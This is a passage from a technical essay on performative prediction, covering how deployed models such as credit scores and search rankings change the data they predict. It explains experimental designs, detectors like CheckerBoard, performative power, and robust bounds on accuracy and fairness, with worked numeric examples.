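where b is the effect of the model and c is an outside trend. Because θ and t rise together, the data determine only that a = 8 and b + c = 2. The model may have caused the whole increase (b = 2, c = 0) or none of it (b = 0, c = 2). It may even have added 5 points a quarter while an improving economy took away 3. A fourth quarter on the same schedule would bring a rate of 16% in every case, so more data of this kind don't help.

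Barboza and colleagues note that changes with different causes can look the same in the joint distribution of features and outcomes. Retraining makes the causes harder to tell apart, because the bank chooses each new model in response to the data. If a long recession raises defaults, the retrained model predicts more of them, and defaults stay high because the recession continues. The bank's records then contain high predictions followed by high default rates, even if the predictions had no effect on defaults.

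### Going back to an old model

The obvious test is to redeploy the first model in the fourth quarter, which returns θ to 1 while time moves on. The formula then gives a rate of 10 + 3c percent. This is 10% if the model caused the whole increase and 16% if it caused none. A result of 13% would mean that the model and the trend each contributed one percentage point a quarter.

This reading depends on the trend staying linear. The model could also have caused the whole increase, and a recession could have added 3 points in the fourth quarter. A bank can guard against such coincidences by switching between the two models several times on randomly chosen dates, so that outside events are equally likely to fall under either model.

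Memory can also be mistaken for an outside trend. Suppose outside conditions are constant but defaults lead to further defaults, so the rate is 5 + 0.5d + θ, where d is last quarter's rate. If the bank had already been raising θ for some time and the rate was 8% before the first quarter, the next three rates are again 10%, 12% and 14%. Redeploying the first model now gives 13%, just as it would if the model and an outside trend had each caused half of the increase. To tell these cases apart, the bank has to keep the first model in place for longer.

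| Explanation | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 | Quarter 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only, no memory | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Outside trend only | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Model and trend, half each | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Model only, with memory | 13 | 12.5 | 12.25 |

In the last row, the rate approaches 12% and never returns to 10%, because the population was still adjusting when the bank first used that model. The economy may also change during each extra quarter of waiting.

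Some effects may not reverse at all. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of the social network X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction. According to the University of St. Gallen's summary of the study, switching it off had no effect on political attitudes, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following under the chronological feed. Anyone who had tested only switching the algorithm off would have concluded that it didn't influence opinions. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms switched the algorithm off and found no political effects. They may have missed an effect for the same reason, but the X study doesn't prove this.

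### Running two models at once

A bank can also randomly assign borrowers to two models in the same quarter, as in Lee and Zrnic's two-model algorithm. If half the borrowers get θ = 1 and the other half get θ = 3, the formula without memory gives a difference of 2b between the halves, because the outside trend, linear or not, cancels out.

A holdout group is a small random group that stays on an old model for years while everyone else gets each new one. Changes within the holdout show the outside trend, and the gap between the groups shows the combined effect of all the updates since. Keeping people on an outdated model puts them at a disadvantage, which is a reason to make the group small, but small groups give noisy estimates. In a holdout of 1,000 borrowers with a default rate of 10%, the standard error of that rate is nearly one percentage point.

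A simultaneous comparison of two models still works when the population has memory, but memory changes what it measures. If the default rate is 5 + 0.5d + θ and d is each group's own previous rate, the gap between θ = 1 and θ = 3 is 2 points after one quarter, 3 after two and 3.5 after three, approaching 4. A one-quarter experiment therefore measures half of the long-run effect. If the same borrowers alternate between the two models every quarter, the gap settles at 1.33 points, a third of the long-run effect, because each rate partly reflects the other model. Random assignment makes people's histories from before the experiment similar across groups, but the result then holds for people with that mix of histories, and the X experiment suggests that it can differ for others.

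The comparison fails if people affect one another. Suppose borrowers in one group owe money to borrowers in the other, so that d is now the previous default rate of the whole population. The gap between the groups then stays at 2 points forever, although moving everyone from θ = 1 to θ = 3 would eventually raise the default rate by 4 points. A holdout group is more misleading, because its default rate rises when the bank changes the model used for everyone else, and the bank mistakes its own influence for an outside trend. Assigning whole towns instead of individuals reduces the problem if most debts stay within a town, but leaves far fewer units to compare.

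Models can also affect each other through their training data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, 2023) calls this symbiosis bias. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) gives the example of a new recommendation algorithm that favours recent posts. Its users click on more recent posts, and if the old algorithm learns from those clicks, its recommendations change too. The control group then no longer shows what the old algorithm would have done alone. Training each algorithm only on data from its own users removes the link but leaves each with less data, which especially handicaps a new algorithm that serves a small share of users. Brennan examined this design and two others, one that randomises clusters and one that divides the content as well as the users. Each reduced the bias somewhat but had its own problems.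 Data from a large test on a global recommender system confirmed that the bias occurs in practice.

Even without interference, a control group is informative only if the experimenter knows what it received. Around the 2020 US election, Meta changed its news feed during an experiment that used it as the control for a chronological feed. The groups were still comparable, but the result applied to an unusual version of Meta's news feed.

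### When recorded predictions are enough

Lenders and hospitals often can't run randomised experiments. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies whether ordinary records can replace an experiment if they include the prediction made for each person. In the paper's set-up, a person's features X determine the prediction ŷ, and both affect the outcome. The goal is to learn the expected outcome for every combination of features and prediction. A bank that knew this could estimate outcomes under a new model without deploying it, by plugging in that model's predictions.

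Without recorded predictions, the bank is bound to make errors when it changes models. Suppose the outcome is g(X) + αŷ plus noise, where X is the features and ŷ is the deployed model's prediction. If the bank learns outcomes from features alone, its estimate includes the old model's influence. If a new model's predictions differ from the old ones by d (root mean square), the estimate's mean squared error rises by α²d². With α = 0.5 and d = 4 points, it rises by 4.

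Recording the predictions doesn't solve the problem by itself. A deterministic model always gives the same prediction for the same features, so the data never show the outcomes of people with those features under a different prediction. If the outcome is x + 0.5ŷ and the deployed model predicts 2x, every observed outcome is 2x, apart from noise. The bank could explain these data equally well by a direct effect of 2x and no effect of the prediction, or by no direct effect and an outcome equal to ŷ. If a new model predicts 3x, the first explanation implies an outcome of 2x and the second implies 3x, while the true outcome is 2.5x. Here x and ŷ move together, as t and θ did in the bank's quarterly figures.

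Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give three conditions under which the ambiguity disappears. The safest is randomness in the predictions, which lets the bank evaluate any new model whose prediction for each person is one the old model had some chance of making. Noise added to protect privacy may be enough. In lending, however, this would mean assigning interest rates partly at random, which regulation currently prevents.

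Another condition is that the deployed model is more complex than the direct effect of the features. If the model in the example predicts 2x + x² instead, outcomes become 2x + 0.5x². If the direct effect is linear, the curvature must come from the prediction, so the coefficient of ŷ must be 0.5. The general result also requires the direct effect and the effect of the prediction to add up without interacting. Since many modern models have far more parameters than they need, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect the complexity condition to hold often. But the data can't confirm it, because a direct effect of 2x + 0.5x² and a prediction with no effect would produce the same outcomes.

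The remaining condition, for models that sort people into a few categories, is that features affect the outcome smoothly. The bank can then compare people on either side of a cutoff, as in the Wisconsin dropout study. To extend the estimate to people far from the cutoff, the bank must again assume that the two effects are additive.

Experiments with simulated effects on US census data show that these conditions matter. With 200,000 training records and a deterministic linear model, including the recorded prediction as an input made the results worse. The learner attributed everything to the prediction, which failed when another model made the predictions. When the deployed model was random, more complex or discrete, the same method performed about as well as one trained directly on data from the new model. With that many records, a small amount of noise was enough. With 5,000 records, errors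 grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the old ones, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing models gradually.

The analysis assumes that features don't respond to the model, which excludes applicants who close credit lines to improve their scores. It also assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect another person's outcome. It doesn't include dates or histories, which matters when a bank pools several years of records. If every model was deterministic, two applicants with the same features can have different predictions only because they applied in different years. This looks like the variation the method needs, but the bank still can't separate the effect of θ from the effect of t. Randomness in the predictions within each quarter avoids this problem.

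### Estimating the map from several deployments

The same problem affects methods that estimate D(θ) by trying out several models. In *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction*, Bracale, Maity and colleagues (2025) assume that a model changes the data only by changing which of a few actions people choose. In their main example, an employer hires applicants who score above a threshold θ, and workers decide whether to acquire a skill. Skilled and unskilled workers have different but fixed score distributions, and the threshold affects only how many workers become skilled.

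A worker acquires the skill if it costs less than the expected gain,

I(θ) = wage × (chance that a skilled worker passes − chance that an unskilled worker passes).

The employer knows the gain but not the workers' costs. It tries several thresholds, records the share of skilled workers under each, and fits a rising curve relating that share to the gain. For example, if the wage is 1 and a threshold lets through 80% of skilled and 30% of unskilled workers, the gain is 0.5. If 40% of workers then become skilled, 40% must have costs below 0.5. The employer can now predict a share of 40% for any threshold with the same gain, even one it has never used.

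Bracale and colleagues assume that samples from each D(θ) are independent, and that the distribution of scores for each action and the distribution of costs are fixed. Nothing in the method depends on the date or on earlier thresholds. If the employer raises the gain step by step while training courses become cheaper, the estimated effect of the gain will include the effect of the cheaper courses. In the two-action version, the algorithm chooses thresholds at random to estimate the curve efficiently. This also offers some protection, because a steady trend is then unlikely to correlate with the gain.

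Past thresholds still affect the data when thresholds are set at random, because workers who acquired the skill last year keep it when the threshold changes. This year's share of skilled workers therefore partly reflects last year's threshold. Returning to the same gain at different times would show that a trend or past thresholds had affected the share, but not which.

### The CheckerBoard detector

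A more modest goal is to find out whether predictions affect the data at all. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) designed a detector for this, CheckerBoard, in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*. It replaces the deployed model's predictions with an artificial pattern. In a two-class task, it divides the range of one feature into blocks and predicts class 1 and class 0 in alternating blocks. After a fixed number of instances, called a trial, it swaps the labels.

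If a prediction attracts more cases of the same kind, the cases that receive that prediction should become more common during a trial. The detector compares the first and last 100 instances of each trial and records how the frequency of correctly and incorrectly predicted cases changed. A Mann–Whitney U test then checks whether the two sets of changes differ. Outside drift may also make some cases more common, but it usually continues regardless of which label a block currently has, so over many swaps it should affect both sets about equally.

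Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the detector on artificial streams of 100,000 instances. They repeated each setting 50 times and usually used 1,000 instances per trial. The data came from clusters, and each prediction that matched a cluster's target raised or lowered that cluster's weight by σ. The detection rates below come from two of their supplementary experiments.

| Strength of the effect, σ | Predictions make cases rarer | Predictions make cases of one class more common |
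|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The detector finds strong effects reliably but can't distinguish the weakest from none. Longer trials helped because they gave the feedback more time to build up. Across the experiments, false detections occurred in 0 to 20% of runs without any effect. The upper end is far above the test's 1% significance level, although Gower-Winter and colleagues consider these rates low. One possible reason for the excess is that the test assumes the two sets of changes are independent, but they come from the same windows.

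The researchers simulated sudden outside drift by moving all clusters to random new positions. False detections stayed rare, and real effects remained detectable unless the moves came more often than once per trial. Gradual drift, with clusters moving slowly in random directions, caused no visible loss of accuracy. It can still cause a false detection if a cluster crosses from one block into the next before a trial ends, because the crossing looks like an effect of the predictions. A seasonal pattern that matched the timing of the swaps would presumably be the worst case, because the errors would no longer average out.

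Gower-Winter and colleagues also tested two standard drift detectors: ADWIN, which monitors the features, and DDM, which monitors the model's errors. With a simple threshold classifier, ADWIN detected all but the weakest effects and did better than CheckerBoard. DDM detected none, because the feedback made the data easier to predict and so errors didn't rise. Neither detector worked reliably with a classifier that guessed at random, because random guesses didn't push the data in any direction. ADWIN would also raise an alarm in a recession, and its user couldn't tell that alarm from one caused by the model's feedback.

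CheckerBoard works less well when it shares the stream with a deployed model. It could give up 75% of the instances to the random classifier before detection dropped markedly, but with the threshold classifier, detection already suffered at 25%. The threshold classifier soon pushed the population into a stable state, and the data then stopped changing. A bank whose retraining has converged may therefore find no drift even though its model strongly influences the data.

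No real dataset with a known effect of this kind existed, so the researchers added artificial feedback to three real datasets. The detector was almost perfect on the water quality and loan data, except at the weakest setting. It failed completely on the credit card data, where only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent. At that rate, only about one in six windows of 100 transactions contains a fraud, which is too few to measure a change in frequency.

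The main obstacle to using the detector is that many of its predictions are wrong by design. It assigns each label to each block half of the time, so about half of the forced predictions are wrong however easy the task is. If it handled 100,000 loan applications, it would make roughly 50,000 errors. That might be tolerable for a small share of messages in a spam filter, but hardly for deciding who gets treatment in a hospital. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need another method. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) pursues the related aim of building classifiers that withstand the drift their own predictions cause.

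### Measuring a platform's influence

For a regulator, the size of a company's influence matters more than whether it exists. *Performative Power* (2022) defines this influence as the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause with the actions available to it. If z(u) is person u's data now and z_f(u) is what it would be under action f, performative power is

P = the maximum over actions f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

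Unlike the sensitivity ε, performative power includes changes that cancel out across the population. If a new scoring rule makes two applicants with scores of 600 and 700 swap scores, each score changes by 100 points, but the distribution stays the same. Performative power is therefore at least as large as the shift in the distribution, if both use the same measure of distance.

A firm without performative power can only fit the data as they are. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a price taker in economics, a firm too small to influence the market price. They also report a simple theoretical model in which a monopolist has the most performative power and two firms with interchangeable services have none.

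Because P is a maximum, the measured effect of any single action gives a lower bound on P. *Performative Power* uses an existing study of search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first raised clicks per view by 0.0048, or 21%. This gives a bound for the whole platform only if one person's clicks don't affect another's. Otherwise, changing a few people's pages could have a different effect from changing everyone's.

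Companies can run such experiments on their own systems, but outsiders usually can't. According to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), the alternatives for independent researchers are limited by what a platform makes public, by its policies and by low compliance. A browser extension gets around some of these limits by changing the page on the user's own computer. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) used one to rearrange Google and Bing results for 85 participants over five months. For each search, the extension chose an arrangement at random before the page appeared, which took about 40 milliseconds. Since all arrangements were in use at once, news events and changes to Google's algorithm couldn't systematically favour one of them.

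After cleaning, the sample contained 45,625 clicks, almost all on Google. Swapping the first two results cut the original top result's share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Moving it to third place lowered its share by 27 percentage points. On pages with Google's shopping box, a lower position, advertisements and the box together reduced its clicks by 66%, but these pages made up only 3.2% of the data.

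Whichever result came first received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the tested rankings are close to performatively stable. A search engine that learned only from raw clicks would tend to keep whatever order it started with. The original order still seemed to be the best of those tested, because its top result attracted more clicks in first place than the other results did in that position.

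The experiment also had to assume that rearranging a page doesn't affect the same person's later searches, so the researchers kept the changes small, and early users didn't appear to notice them. An earlier experiment on Bing for the European Commission ended after one week because users reacted to the lower quality. Small changes make the assumption more credible, but they don't show the effect of years of lower ranking, during which people might learn to scroll further or switch search engines.

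Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show how such a result could inform an antitrust case. Suppose 80% of a website's visitors from search engines come through Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. If the average effect of a lower ranking is four fifths of 66%, Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's search traffic. The website's figures are invented, so the 30% only illustrates the method.

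Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured the effect of the AI-written summaries at the top of many Google results. Their browser extension hid the summaries from a random group among 1,065 US participants for two weeks. On searches that triggered a summary, people clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results per search when they saw it and 0.61 when it was hidden. Agarwal and Sen first reported this as a 38% reduction in clicks and later as 39.8%. On searches that triggered no summary, the groups behaved alike, which supports the view that the summaries caused the difference.

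Agarwal and Sen contrast their design with a study that compared traffic to English Wikipedia with traffic to other language versions around the launch of the summaries. In that comparison, anything else that affected English-language traffic at the same time would look like an effect of the launch. In their own experiment, the extension redirected a third group to Google's conversational AI Mode. Many people in this group left the study or bypassed the extension, so the remaining participants were no longer a random sample.

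A thousand participants are also too few to affect the websites they visit. If Google's summaries reduce traffic everywhere, publishers may write less or block Google's access, which would change the material that the search engine and its AI learn from. A two-week experiment with a browser extension doesn't trigger that response, so it measures only how users react to the page.

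## Bounds for when the model of the shift is wrong

Any map that a bank estimates from a few deployments will be wrong somewhere. It may leave out the economy, people's memories of older scoring rules, or a feature that applicants have learned to adjust. How much these errors matter depends on whether the bank trusts the map, hedges against errors in it, or does without one and only bounds how far the data could move.

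### Optimising against a fitted map

*Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2024) studies a learner that treats its map of the shift as correct. The learner deploys randomly drawn models and records one data point under each. It then fits a map from a simple family D_β(θ), where β might be the strength of people's reaction. Finally, it computes the model with the lowest performative risk under the fitted map, which takes no further deployments.

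The true risk of this plug-in model exceeds that of the optimal model for two reasons. Misspecification error is the largest gap, over all models, between the true risk and the risk under the best-fitting map in the family. It remains even with unlimited data. Estimation error is the largest gap between the risks under that best-fitting map and under the one the learner actually fitted. Lin and Zrnic prove that

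PR(plug-in) − PR(optimal) ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + estimation error).

To see why, let e be the sum of the two errors, so that the fitted map gives any model's risk to within e. The plug-in model's true risk is at most e above its fitted risk. Its fitted risk is no higher than the optimal model's, because the learner chose the plug-in model to minimize fitted risk. The optimal model's fitted risk is at most e above its true risk.

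Estimation error shrinks roughly like 1/√n with the number of data points n, so halving it takes four times as much data. Lin and Zrnic compare this with a bandit algorithm that assumes no family of maps, whose excess risk shrinks like n^(−1/(p+1)) for a model with p parameters. With five parameters, halving that risk takes 64 times as much data. The bandit algorithm has no misspecification error, so it does better with enough data, but a learner with limited data may never have enough.

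Their example is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 + μθ + ηθ², where θ is the predicted chance of heads. The learner wrongly assumes the probability is 0.5 + βθ. If it tries predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fitted β approaches μ + 0.75η. With μ = 0.1 and η = 0.3, β is 0.325 and the plug-in prediction is 0.964, which has a true squared error of 0.117. The optimal prediction is 1, with an error of 0.100, while retraining settles at 0.736, with an error of 0.194. Even with the wrong model, the plug-in prediction removes more than four fifths of retraining's excess error over the optimum.

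The theorem alone wouldn't have justified using it, though. The misspecification error is 0.075, so the theorem guarantees only an error of at most 0.25, which is worse than retraining achieves. The actual excess is about a ninth of the bound.

### When a wrong map is worse than none

The biased coin from the first section, where the forecaster predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, shows how wrong a map can be before retraining does better. Suppose the forecaster knows the coin's own bias μ but misestimates the feedback strength ε as ε̂. The plug-in model is then θ = μ/(1 − 2ε̂), while retraining leads to the stable model, θ = μ/(1 − ε). If ε is 0.25, the plug-in model has lower risk than the stable one when ε̂ is between 0.125 and 0.3125, so the forecaster can underestimate the feedback by as much as half but overestimate it by at most a quarter. For the same ε, with μ = 0.1 and ε̂ = 0.4,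 the plug-in forecaster gives one outcome probability 1 and has a risk of 0.275, compared with 0.232 for the stable model and 0.25 for always predicting ½.

Omitting history or outside causes can produce such errors. If the coin moves only 20% of the remaining distance each round, an experiment that keeps each model for one round measures a fifth of the true feedback, which is too little to do better than retraining. Keeping each model for four rounds measures 59%, which is enough. An outside trend that rises along with θ, as in the previous section, raises the estimate, and overestimating the feedback is more dangerous than underestimating it.

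Some omissions cause only limited error. If the fitted map correctly describes 95% of people and the other 5% behave arbitrarily, the misspecification adds at most 0.2 to the excess risk for a loss between 0 and 1. The 5% could be an outside group that changes with the economy, as in Lee and Zrnic's mixture. If the map leaves out one parameter that people react to, and the learner varied all parameters independently, the Wasserstein error is at most the strength of the omitted effect times the parameter's largest value. Neither bound covers a recession that affects everybody.

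In their simulations, Lin and Zrnic compared the plug-in method with a form of retraining that takes gradient steps and ignores the feedback, and with a derivative-free method that estimates slopes from observed losses. In one set, the models had 5 or 10 parameters. The data's response to them had a linear and a quadratic part, but the fitted map included only the linear part. Over 50,000 samples, the plug-in method's excess risk quickly approached zero when the quadratic part was absent, and otherwise levelled off at a value that reflected the size of the quadratic part. Retraining also settled quickly, but at a suboptimal model, while the derivative-free method improved slowly.

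In another set of experiments, people changed their features to raise their scores, with a penalty that grew as the size of the change raised to the power 2, 2.5 or 3. The learner always assumed a power of 2. The results followed the same pattern as before, including with real credit records. On the credit records, however, the plug-in method was more accurate than retraining by a smaller margin, and all the plotted accuracies were between roughly 74% and 80%.

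These tests favor the method in one respect, because every data point came from a population that had already responded to its own randomly drawn model. A bank that redeploys quarterly would see responses to only four models a year, unless it could give different applicants different rules. Lin and Zrnic don't address populations that take time to respond, which they leave to future work.

### Guarding against nearby maps

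More data can't always show which map is right. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) studies a learner that has data only from before deployment. If the effect of predictions on the chance of each outcome is linear and known exactly, the learner can correct its loss for the change and learn about as well as usual. If the strength of the effect is known only within an interval, some error remains however much data the learner has. If the shift can be arbitrary, no learner can guarantee a nearly optimal classifier.

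One of their examples is a pessimistic diagnosis that makes a disease more likely to progress. Suppose a patient's chance of progression is 40% without it and 0.4 + 0.6a with it. A prediction of remission is wrong 40% of the time. A prediction of progression is wrong 48% of the time if a = 0.2 and 30% of the time if a = 0.5. Records from before deployment contain no information about a, so a doctor who knows only that it lies between 0.2 and 0.5 can't tell which prediction is more accurate. A cautious doctor would predict remission, because its error rate is lower than the worst case for the alternative. (Here the more accurate prediction can also be the one that harms the patient, which is a reason not to judge such a model by accuracy alone.)

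*Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) turns this kind of caution into a general method. The learner starts from an assumed map D and considers every map D′ whose distributions stay within a radius ρ of it:

KL(D′(θ) ‖ D(θ)) ≤ ρ for every θ.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(P/Q) under P, which is zero when the distributions P and Q are equal. The learner then chooses the model with the lowest worst-case risk over all these maps. If the true map is within the radius, the chosen model's true risk can't exceed that worst-case risk.

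For a small radius, the worst-case risk is approximately

PR(θ) + √(2ρ × variance of the loss),

with both the risk and the variance computed under the assumed map. The method therefore penalises models whose losses vary a lot, since a small change in the data could then do much harm.

The table shows how the radius changes the robust choice of the forecaster who overestimated the coin's feedback (ε̂ = 0.4 instead of 0.25, with μ = 0.1). The choices are exact, and the predictions are for X = +1.

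| Radius ρ | θ | Predicted chance of heads | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plug-in) | 0.50 | 100% | 0.275 |
| 0.005 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.235 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 68% | 0.230 |
| 0.0162 | 0.06 | 56% | 0.239 |
| 0.0204 or more | 0 | 50% | 0.250 |

A radius of 0.01 almost reaches the lowest possible risk, 0.230, and does slightly better than retraining, at 0.232. The smallest radius that contains the true map at every permitted θ is 0.0162. A forecaster who used that radius would do worse than one who retrained, and the guaranteed risk of 0.249 would be barely lower than the risk of always predicting 50%. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* also reports that an intermediate radius works best in its credit-scoring tests. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, the robust model can still have a low true risk when the assumed map is far from the true one.

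To choose a good radius, the learner needs evidence about the true map. One option is to deploy a few trial models, estimate the divergence between the assumed and observed data for each, and use the largest estimate as the radius. Another is to compute the robust model for several radii and keep the radius whose model performs best in trials. Both methods test only a few models under the conditions at the time, so a radius that a bank calibrates during a boom may be too small in a recession.

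In the coin example, the full radius is larger than needed at small θ because the forecaster's error grows with θ. At θ = 0.06 the assumed map is almost right, but the method guards against errors as large as those at θ = 0.5. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, let the radius depend on the deployed model, though they seek a stable model instead of an optimal one. They also use Wasserstein distance instead of KL divergence, so their ball can include distributions that a KL ball excludes because some of their outcomes have zero probability under the assumed distribution. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) also allows Wasserstein sets and sets that limit moments such as the mean. Its reference distribution can come from experts instead of data.

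In the method of Wang and colleagues, the learner collects data after each deployment and replaces each point ξ by the worst nearby point ζ, the one that maximises

ℓ(ζ; θ) − λ‖ξ − ζ‖².

It then retrains on these worse points. A small penalty λ corresponds to a large radius. The procedure converges to a robust stable model under conditions similar to those for ordinary retraining.

This kind of robustness doesn't always change the model. In the default-rate example with a constant λ above 1, the worst nearby point multiplies every prediction error by the same factor, so the robust loss is λ/(λ − 1) times the ordinary squared error. The best fit is still the average default rate, and retraining still settles at 2.5%. The bank learns that its loss could be larger, but its prediction doesn't improve, because the outcomes could move in either direction.

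### How much accuracy a classifier can lose after deployment

A bank may also want to know how much worse its current rule could get, without looking for a better one. *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023) bounds the error rate of a classifier h on the data that h itself produces. The bound is h's error rate on the original data plus two terms. The first is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the class achieves on the old and new data. The second is the largest possible change, from the old data to the new, in how often two classifiers disagree.

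Suppose the classifier h is wrong about 10% of past applicants, and another classifier h′ is wrong about 6% of past applicants and 7% of new ones. The two can disagree on at most 16% of past applicants. If the disagreement rate can rise by at most 5 points, they disagree on at most 21% of new applicants. Since h′ is wrong about 7% of new applicants, h is wrong about at most 28% of them. This argument comes from domain adaptation, the study of models that must work on data from a different source than their training data, and it holds whether or not h caused the shift.

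The bank can't compute this in advance because it hasn't seen the new data. Chen and colleagues suggest assuming a model of how people respond, but the resulting map could again be wrong. As an alternative, they suggest taking the worst case over several predicted distributions, which is the same as using a robust set.

More specific assumptions give simpler formulas. One such assumption is covariate shift, where people's features change but the chance of each outcome given the features stays the same. If, under this assumption, applicants can move their features by at most B to pass a threshold, training on the old data adds error at most proportional to √(B × e), where e is the error on the old data of the classifier that performs best after deployment. Because of the square root, cutting B to a tenth only cuts the bound to about a third.

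Under label shift, which the paper calls target shift, the share of positive outcomes changes but the features of people with each outcome stay the same. For this case, Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If the share of positive outcomes changes from p to p′, the classifier's error on either the old or the new data must be at least

|p − p′| × (1 − |TPR − FPR|)/2.

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, the shares of people with positive and negative outcomes, respectively, whom the classifier labels positive. For rates of 80% and 20% and a change from 40% to 60%, the bound is 4%. But a classifier with those rates is wrong 20% of the time on both datasets, so the bound is correct but not useful here.

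In their simulations, the upper bounds were of the same magnitude as the actual losses under label shift, but relatively loose under covariate shift. The bounds also held in a simulation based on more than 300,000 real credit scores, in which each round's lending decisions changed the scores for the next. In all of these tests, the researchers wrote the rules for how people respond, and they say a natural next step is to use data on how real people respond.

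### A budget for shift of any cause

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) gives bounds on fairness between groups, not on accuracy. The new data can come from any distribution within a budget B of the old one, whatever caused the shift. Applicants may have reacted to the rule, the economy may have changed, or the original sample may have been unrepresentative. One measure of fairness is demographic parity, under which a rule approves the same share of each group.

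Let Q be the share of a group that would repay. The rule approves a share TPR of those people and a share FPR of the others, so its approval rate for the group is

FPR + Q × (TPR − FPR).

Under label shift, TPR and FPR stay fixed. If Q changes by at most B, the approval rate therefore changes by at most B × |TPR − FPR|. With two groups, the changes can add up, which gives

new gap ≤ old gap + B₁|TPR₁ − FPR₁| + B₂|TPR₂ − FPR₂|.

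Suppose a bank approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, in both groups. If 70% of one group and 60% of the other would repay, the approval rates are 62% and 56%, a gap of 6 points. With a budget of 5 points per group, each repayment rate can change by up to 5 points and each approval rate by up to 3, so the gap can grow to at most 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 points. It reaches 12 if repayment rises to 75% in the first group and falls to 55% in the second. If a recession instead lowers both repayment rates by 5 points, the gap stays at 6.

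The formula also implies that the gap can grow more under a more accurate rule. With a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, the same budget could add 9 points to the gap instead of 6. It would add nothing under a rule that approves people at random. The same reasoning bounds the change in accuracy. The error rate is Q(1 − TPR) + (1 − Q)FPR, so it changes by at most B × |1 − TPR − FPR|. This bound is zero for the bank with rates of 80% and 20%, because it makes mistakes equally often on positive and negative cases.

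For covariate shift, the budget limits how much the mix of features changes. Let ω be a feature value's frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the old data. If the rule approves a share r of a group, that group adds at most √(r(1 − r) × variance of ω) to the gap. If the rule approves half of each group and the variance is 0.04, so that ratios typically differ from 1 by about 0.2, two groups could add up to 20 percentage points.

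### The census test

Chen, Raab and colleagues tested the bounds on 1,599,229 records from the American Community Survey, covering all fifty US states from 2014 to 2018. Classifiers used ten features, such as age and occupation, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The groups were women and men, each with its own threshold. The researchers applied classifiers trained in one state to another state in the same year, and classifiers trained on 2014 data to the same state in 2018.

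They first scored how strongly each variable had shifted. Differences between states were mostly covariate shift. Race scored 0.255, and class of worker, hours worked and sex each scored about 0.03, while income scored 0.00013. Over time within a state, label shift dominated, with income scoring 0.1 and every feature below 0.01. This is probably partly because the $50,000 line stayed fixed while wages rose.

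The label-shift bound overestimated how much the gap grew over time but had the right order of magnitude. The covariate-shift bound on demographic parity was useful for moves between states only at some combinations of thresholds. A related bound for equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people with positive outcomes, also overestimated the change but was tighter for accurate classifiers.

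This is better evidence than most in the field, because the shifts really happened. But the classifiers were hypothetical and nobody's income depended on them, so the test covers only outside change. The four years also fell within a long economic expansion. In a recession, both the applicants and their chances of repaying may change. Chen, Raab and colleagues note that their two bounds can't simply be combined when both shifts occur together.

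### Justifying the size of the budget

A radius or budget can cover everything that D(θ) leaves out, including recessions, memories and rivals. The bank no longer has to model these causes, but it has to justify the size it chooses for the radius or budget. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) bounds the part of the shift caused by people's reactions, based on the share of people who react to predictions. If at most 10% of applicants react, and none can move their credit score by more than 30 points, the distribution of scores moves by at most 3 points in Wasserstein distance. A bank could estimate both figures from a survey or an experiment, but it has no comparable way to bound the shift caused by a recession.

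Past variation is an unreliable guide to the size of the budget. The share of patients with sepsis alerts was steady before COVID-19, which would have suggested a budget of one or two points, but the share then rose by 12 points. In the lending example, a budget of 12 points per group would raise the bound on the approval gap from 12 points to about 20, which is probably too high for the bank to learn anything from it.

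The budget also has to cover the whole time the rule is in use. If repayment can move by 1 point a quarter, a rule that stays in place for four years needs a budget of 16 points. If the quarterly changes are independent and equally likely to go up or down, the typical total is about 4 points, but a worst-case budget has to allow for all of them going the same way. Memory increases the budget needed even after a single outside event. If each point of last quarter's default rate adds 0.4 points to this quarter's, a lasting one-point rise in the baseline raises the rate by 1 point at first and eventually by 1.67 under a fixed prediction, so a budget based on the first quarter would be too small by the second.

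The bank can check afterwards whether the shift stayed within the budget B by comparing new data with the old. If it didn't, the guarantee no longer applies and the bank should review the rule. For label shift, however, the bank has to wait for borrowers to repay or default, so it may take years of lending to learn that the budget was too small.

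## Guarantees that assume nothing about how the data shift

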